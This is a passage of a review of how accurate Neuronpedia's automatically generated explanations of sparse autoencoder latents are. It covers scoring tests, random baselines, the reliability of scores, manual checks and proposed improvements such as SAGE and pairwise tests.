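Players received a score when they submitted an explanation. It is unclear whether Neuronpedia also scores, by default, the millions of explanations that language models have written since. Neither the scorer's README nor Lin and Chanin's post addresses this, and Neuronpedia's autointerp server scores explanations on request. Visitors can't assume that an explanation has passed any test unless they can see a score and the method that produced it.

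### Broad explanations and easy tests

Detection with random texts is usually the easy version of the "stop" test. Twenty random snippets will rarely contain the word "stop", let alone in the wrong context, so an explanation that is far too broad can get a perfect score.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find automatic explanations in general overly broad and too simple for latents with several meanings. They look for non-activating sentences similar to the activating ones, so that a wrong explanation is more likely to fail, and report that this exposes biases in existing methods. They also improved explanations by building them from separate components instead of a single sentence, and by refining them over several rounds in a tree structure.

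EleutherAI had already seen the problem in 2024. It tried taking counterexamples from latents with similar decoder directions, but left the results in an appendix because it hadn't fully accounted for similar latents firing together. Paulo and colleagues also say that the choice of non-activating texts needs work. So nobody here defends random texts as more than an easy starting point. But near-miss texts are rare in ordinary writing, so a score based only on them would make most explanations look worse than they are in everyday use. They are still the right texts for choosing between two similar explanations.

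EleutherAI also tested explanations in reverse. A model wrote ten texts to fit each explanation, and EleutherAI checked whether the latent fired on them. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations, the latent didn't fire. The explanations may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

Explanations can also be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from only the top-activating examples did worse on weaker activations than explanations written from a broader sample. Tests that use only the most strongly activating texts can't detect this. A single explanation can be both too broad and too narrow. For example, "female pronouns" covers many texts on which the "shelled" neuron doesn't fire and leaves out the one word on which it does.

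### Similar scores for untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a good score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to explain 100 latents from each SAE and to score the explanations, mainly by fuzzing.

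For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared. Scores there were close to chance, which shows that the test doesn't give high scores to everything. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. Earlier work at Anthropic had also found that scores clearly separated trained from random models, but those models had only one layer.

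How can an untrained model have latents that are easy to explain? Part of the answer is that many of them seem to respond to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

H = −Σ q_v log q_v

where q_v is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token v. A latent that fires only on "con" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires on many different tokens has a high entropy. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there stand for more abstract things. In the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. The scores missed this difference.

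Even a random network preserves much of the structure of its input, and an SAE may describe that structure faithfully, so Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing real. An explanation such as "the token con" can be true of a latent in an untrained network. But a high score doesn't show that the latent plays a part in anything the model learned to do. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAEs with random baselines.

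*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a related doubt about the SAEs themselves. It reports that random baselines were competitive with a fully trained SAE on four key metrics. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that trained SAEs scored well above randomly initialised ones, so the result seems to depend on the kind of baseline. They also propose a score for a latent's effect on the model's output, which distinguished trained from random directions.

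### Scores that change with the sample

A score is also less useful if it changes whenever someone repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents per experiment in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, varying the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. They measure reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents, and call a share below 0.5 poor.

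| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Simulation and detection scores change little when an explanation is reworded, which suggests that they depend on its meaning. But drawing new examples from the same corpus changed the ranking of the latents almost completely. The ten latents with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

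This does not show in the averages, since mean detection scores for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different corpora. Comparing SAEs by their average scores is still risky, because the choices made in setting up the test together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did.

These results may be somewhat pessimistic for Neuronpedia. Each corpus had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, about a tenth of the text in the README's example for dashboards, so there were probably few examples for many latents. Still, I wouldn't put much weight on a small difference between two latents' scores from a single run.

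Averages can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the usual average gives every latent equal weight, however often it fires. If 10 of 1,000 latents made no sense but produced half of all activations, the average would barely change. The researchers tried weighting each latent by how often it fires instead.

Better explanations may also improve these scores only up to a limit. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that Delphi's explanations fail 38% of the time. They built an agent that forms hypotheses, runs experiments on the model and revises its explanations, but it scored about the same as Delphi. Either the agent's explanations were no better, or the scores couldn't measure the improvement.

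### Testing latents without explanations

When an explanation scores badly, the latent may be hard to understand or the explainer may have described it poorly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, want to separate these two causes by measuring interpretability without an explanation. They also question whether a latent needs a short description to count as interpretable. In their view, it's enough that a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't.

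Paulo and Belrose's main test is intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five short texts, four that activate the latent and one "intruder" that doesn't, and tries to pick out the intruder. The activating tokens are highlighted in the four texts, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents of a small model, SmolLM2 135M, and were right 64% of the time, or 78% on the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83, so a language model can stand in for people fairly well.

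They also offer a version that compares the texts' embeddings, which takes less compute. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.42 before they fine-tuned the embedding model for the task and 0.78 afterward.

Their results are more favorable to fuzzing than those of van der Ben and colleagues. Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human intruder scores, slightly above the 0.75 for a language model doing the intruder task and well above the 0.48 for detection. Fuzzing and intruder detection both highlight tokens, which may explain some of the agreement. Still, the agreement suggests that, at least for these latents, scoring through a written explanation loses less information than one might fear.

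In a variant of the test, all five texts activated the latent, but the intruder did so at a different strength. When the other four came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. Strong and weak activations therefore often come from recognisably different texts, but detection scoring treats them as the same because it uses only yes-or-no predictions.

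Intruder detection doesn't solve the problem of easy counterexamples, because the intruder is a random text that activates some other latent. If four texts contained "don't stop" and the fifth was about cooking, the intruder would be easy to spot. The test also doesn't show whether a particular explanation is right. Neuronpedia could use the test, which is available in Delphi, to flag latents whose example texts have no visible pattern, but checking the explanations of the other latents would still require a score based on the explanations themselves.

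## How accurate the explanations are when checked

Neuronpedia's makers don't claim that the explanations are reliable. Lin wrote in June 2025 that "there are many times when auto-interp fails to accurately label a feature", but didn't estimate how many. Other researchers have since compared some of these explanations with what the latents do.

### A manual check of 200 latents

Meng and colleagues checked some of Neuronpedia's explanations by hand before using them as training data. They picked 200 random latents from one SAE at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B and compared each explanation with the latent's top-activating examples.

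| Result | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Examples show no coherent pattern | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate explanation | 23 | 11.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate explanation | 22 | 11% |

The 11.5% figure is a misleading measure of the explainer's accuracy because no explainer could have found a pattern in the examples for the 155 latents in the first row. The SAE may have learned directions that mean nothing to people, or the strongest examples may be a poor guide to what these latents do. A shortage of text is probably not the reason, because Neuronpedia made the dashboards for this SAE from 238,145 chat excerpts of 512 tokens, almost 40 times as much text as in the README's example.

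The explainer was right about 23 of 45 latents, or about half. With so few latents, the true rate could plausibly be between 37% and 65%. A perfect explainer would have been right about the other 22 too, but it could still have described a pattern for less than a quarter of the sample, and the correct answer for the rest would have been "unclear".

Explanations at layer 31 may also be worse than at most layers. The sizes of Meng and colleagues' training and test sets imply that over 50,000 explanations passed their judge model's filter at layer 16 of the same model, or at least 19% of that SAE's latents. At layer 31, fewer than 26,200 passed, or at most 10%. Explanations that passed were also more common among latents with low index numbers, which the training of these SAEs favours. A visitor probably has a better chance of finding a good explanation at latent 50 than at latent 200,000.

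Meng and colleagues have an interest in the result, since they propose a rival method. They don't report how many people judged each latent or how often the judges agreed. But they trained their model on Neuronpedia's explanations, so they had little reason to exaggerate how bad those explanations are.

On a random test set at layer 31, the model's explanations agreed 39% of the time with Neuronpedia explanations that had passed the filter. This doesn't show that the model is more accurate than Neuronpedia, because either could be wrong when they disagree. In one case at layer 16, Neuronpedia's explanation is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the model's is "forever". The model's is better here, because the strongest token is always "forever".

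### Explanations that contain the explainer's reasoning

For latent 168799, in the SAE that Meng and colleagues checked, Neuronpedia shows hundreds of words of text about the explanation task instead of a short explanation. The text begins with a remark about what the user wants, repeats the limit of 3 to 20 words, goes through the evidence and breaks off mid-sentence. The explainer is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the explanation type is np_acts-logits-general.

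The latent's strongest tokens include "how", "classics", "currently", "Off" and "feel", which have no obvious connection. The explainer lists "current state", "how things are" and "specific conditions" as possible explanations, but its list doesn't include the possibility that there is no pattern. If it had finished in time, Neuronpedia would probably have published one of these phrases, and a reader would have had less reason to doubt it. Many incoherent latents may get reasonable-sounding explanations this way.

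Four more explanations have the same problem:

- Latent 262094 of a transcoder at layer 5 of Gemma 3 27B has the same explanation type and explainer. Neuronpedia shows a long analysis of words such as "Lookout", "locked" and "time", with no final answer.
- Neuronpedia has a latent that simply fires on "fact". The explainer found a good answer, "'fact' followed by common word parts", and counted its words. It then started checking the rules again and ran out of space.
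- For a latent that fires within titles such as *To Kill a Mockingbird*, Neuronpedia shows a long deliberation that does end in a usable answer, "famous titles and their continuation".
- In another case on Neuronpedia, the explainer copies out its evidence three times and then misreads it. The strongest token in one text is "itt", followed by "in", which comes from "melittin". The explainer decides that it comes from "Acinetobacter".

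The explanations for "fact" and for titles both refer to the limit of 3 to 20 words, so they probably come from the same prompt. These examples don't show how common the problem is. One of the 20 recent explanations listed on Neuronpedia's page for np_acts-logits-general contains reasoning, but all 20 come from the same transcoder and explainer. Searching Neuronpedia's exports for the names of the evidence lists could give a proper count.

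These failures are less harmful than short wrong explanations because anyone can see that something went wrong. They should also be easy to fix. A program could reject any explanation of more than 20 words and run the explainer again. Until then, the "fact" latent may be hard to find by searching, since much of its explanation is about lists and rules.

### Explanations that leave out the effect on the output

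Some latents fire on one kind of word and promote another, as the documentation latent does. Latent 5635 in an SAE at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B fires on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". Neuronpedia's explanation is "References to political events and milestones", but the tokens the latent promotes most include "week", "day" and "year". The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* suggests that the latent fires on events and promotes words for their timing, as in "election year".

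In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues tested explanations of 9,600 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small. They used the explanations that Neuronpedia had published, which GPT-4o mini had written from top-activating examples, so this is a direct test of Neuronpedia's own explanations.

Each explanation faced two tests:

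1. **Input.** Gemini 1.5 Pro read the explanation and wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. The explanation passed if the first five activated the latent more strongly on average.
2. **Output.** The researchers fixed the latent's activation at four different values while the model continued short openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random latents. GPT-4o mini then had to pick the set of texts that fitted the explanation, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

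For comparison, GPT-4o mini also wrote explanations from two kinds of token lists. VocabProj lists the tokens that the latent's direction raises or lowers most, much like the logits on a dashboard. TokenChange amplifies the latent while the model reads 32 random texts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed, for SAEs trained on the residual stream.

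| Source of the explanation | Gemma input | Gemma output | Llama input | Llama output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 56.6 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 71.8 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 64.2 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 72.0 |
| All three kinds of evidence in one prompt | 66.6 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 71.2 |
| All three explanations joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 |

For Gemma, Neuronpedia's explanations did best of the three single methods on inputs and worst on outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues present this as the general pattern, but their results for other models are mixed. On Llama's outputs, Neuronpedia's explanations did as well as TokenChange's and clearly better than VocabProj's. For the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, the three methods were within the margin of error of each other.

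The input results may be the bigger problem for Neuronpedia. In a separate sample of 1,080 latents from the three models, only 46% of its explanations passed. The test is harder than it sounds for latents that rarely fire, because if none of the ten sentences activates the latent, both averages are zero and the explanation fails. Some of the failed explanations may therefore have been correct but too vague for Gemini to write a sentence that activated the latent.

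Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared Neuronpedia's and VocabProj's explanations of 100 Gemma latents by hand. The two explanations were similar for 41% of the latents and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, they described different aspects of the latent, or one was more general than the other. The researchers considered only explanations that had passed both tests, so agreement is probably lower among latents in general.

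The closest equivalent to Neuronpedia's newer explanation types with logits is a prompt that combines top-activating examples with VocabProj's tokens. For Gemma's residual stream, this raised the input score from 56.6% to 66.9%, but the output score only from 49.2% to 52.0%. Combining the examples with TokenChange's tokens raised the output score to 61.9%. Neuronpedia uses different prompts and explainers, but adding logits may mostly improve explanations of when a latent fires, even though Lin added them partly to show what the latent predicts.

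The logits are also uninformative for many latents. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for latents whose direction promotes a coherent group of tokens. Only about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B met their criteria. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises from almost zero in the first layers to over half in the last. The exact shares depend on thresholds they chose by inspection.

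Switching off a latent whose list of logits contains a coherent group of tokens changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparable latents without a coherent group, the median was 0.02 to 0.13. A list of logits that makes sense is therefore good evidence of what the latent does, but a latent without one may have a different role, such as influencing which earlier tokens the model attends to.

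Lists of tokens can also help when there are no examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that were dead according to Neuronpedia's data, meaning no text had activated them. They activated 576 of these using prompts based on the latents' tokens. In most cases, the prompt was a start marker followed by a single token, so it isn't clear how often these latents fire on normal text.

### Testing an explanation before accepting it

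The explainers on Neuronpedia get no feedback on whether their explanations are right. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *SAGE*, a system that tests explanations and revises them. It starts from ten top-activating examples on Neuronpedia and proposes four explanations. For each one, a language model writes a text that should activate the latent if the explanation is right, and the system measures whether it does. Another model then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries a different text.

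One latent in a transcoder at layer 23 of Qwen3-4B shows why testing an explanation on new text helps. An explainer given only the top-activating examples described the latent as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and the latent didn't fire on either, but it does respond to "can't". The top-activating examples couldn't have ruled out the broader explanation because they only contain texts on which the latent fires.

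Han and colleagues compared SAGE with a baseline they call Neuronpedia, for which GPT-5 wrote new explanations from Neuronpedia's examples. SAGE also used GPT-5, so the comparison is a fair way to measure the benefit of testing. It doesn't measure the accuracy of Neuronpedia's published explanations, most of which come from weaker models.

SAGE raised average generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59 and average predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71 across four layers of three models. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences, written from the explanation, that activate the latent to at least half of its highest activation in the examples. Predictive accuracy is a form of simulation scoring.

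The larger gain is partly to be expected, because SAGE revises its explanations until sentences written from them activate the latent, which is almost what generative accuracy measures. The smaller gain is probably a better guide to how much more accurate the explanations are. The experiment covered only 120 latents, ten per layer. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which also ran experiments, scored about the same as Delphi, so testing may not always help.

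SAGE would be expensive to run on whole SAEs because it uses about 26,500 tokens per turn and needs several turns, while an ordinary explanation uses about 1,000 prompt tokens. Its explanations are also long. The one for "can't" includes notes on punctuation, line breaks and "occasional spillover", which is too much for a label in an attribution graph. SAGE would make more sense for the few latents that matter most to an argument.

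### One explanation for many latents

Even an accurate explanation may not tell a reader which latent it belongs to. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed human-written explanations of 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, taken from an earlier study. The 722 latents had only 235 different explanations, and about 82% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The most common explanation, "plural nouns", was given to 101 latents in 18 different places in the two models.

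McCann measures how much uncertainty remains once a reader knows the explanation:

H = Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

where n_a is the number of latents with explanation a and N is the total of 722. If every latent had its own explanation, H would be 0. Here it is 2.85 bits, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely latents. McCann's counts for the two models add up to 747, not 722, so the exact figures may be slightly off.

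Detection scoring can't reveal this problem because it tests one latent at a time. In McCann's data, ten latents at the same place in a model have the explanation "she". Suppose one of them fires on "she" at the start of a sentence and another on "she" after a comma. If the activating texts all contain "she" and the random texts don't, the explanation gets a perfect score for both latents, even though it doesn't distinguish them.

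McCann proposes showing the scorer pairs of texts, one that activates only the latent in question and one that activates only a similar latent, and asking which text fits the explanation better. The explanation "She" would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. The test would cost roughly 32 times as much as a single detection score with McCann's settings, and McCann hasn't run it.

It is only an inference that Neuronpedia's explanations have this problem to the same degree. McCann expects them to be worse, because the experts took more care than an automated explainer would. But the experts' latents weren't a random sample. They were probably unusually similar, since their most common explanations are nearly all about grammar, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs". A random sample from Neuronpedia might contain fewer duplicates, which anyone could check with its exports.

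Some latents on Neuronpedia share an explanation, such as the three in Llama 3.1 8B explained as "cute". These aren't necessarily mistakes, because a model may represent the same concept at several layers, as McCann acknowledges. Each latent still has its own address, but a researcher who writes only that a model uses "the plural nouns latent" is being ambiguous, since dozens of latents that behave differently may fit that description.

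### What visitors can do about errors

Neuronpedia's makers, Lin and Chanin, acknowledge how arbitrary the process is and call many of its settings "vibes-based". They address this mainly by letting visitors check the results.

Entering new text on a dashboard is best for catching explanations that are too broad. Someone who typed "don't" and "won't" would have found the mistake about the "can't" latent in a minute. To check how a latent affects the model's output, a visitor can steer the model with that latent and read the resulting text.

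Requesting another explanation makes sense for the "fact" latent, because the evidence was clear and only the explanation was wrong. For a latent like 168799, a new explainer would receive the same unrelated examples, so even a neater explanation wouldn't be more accurate.
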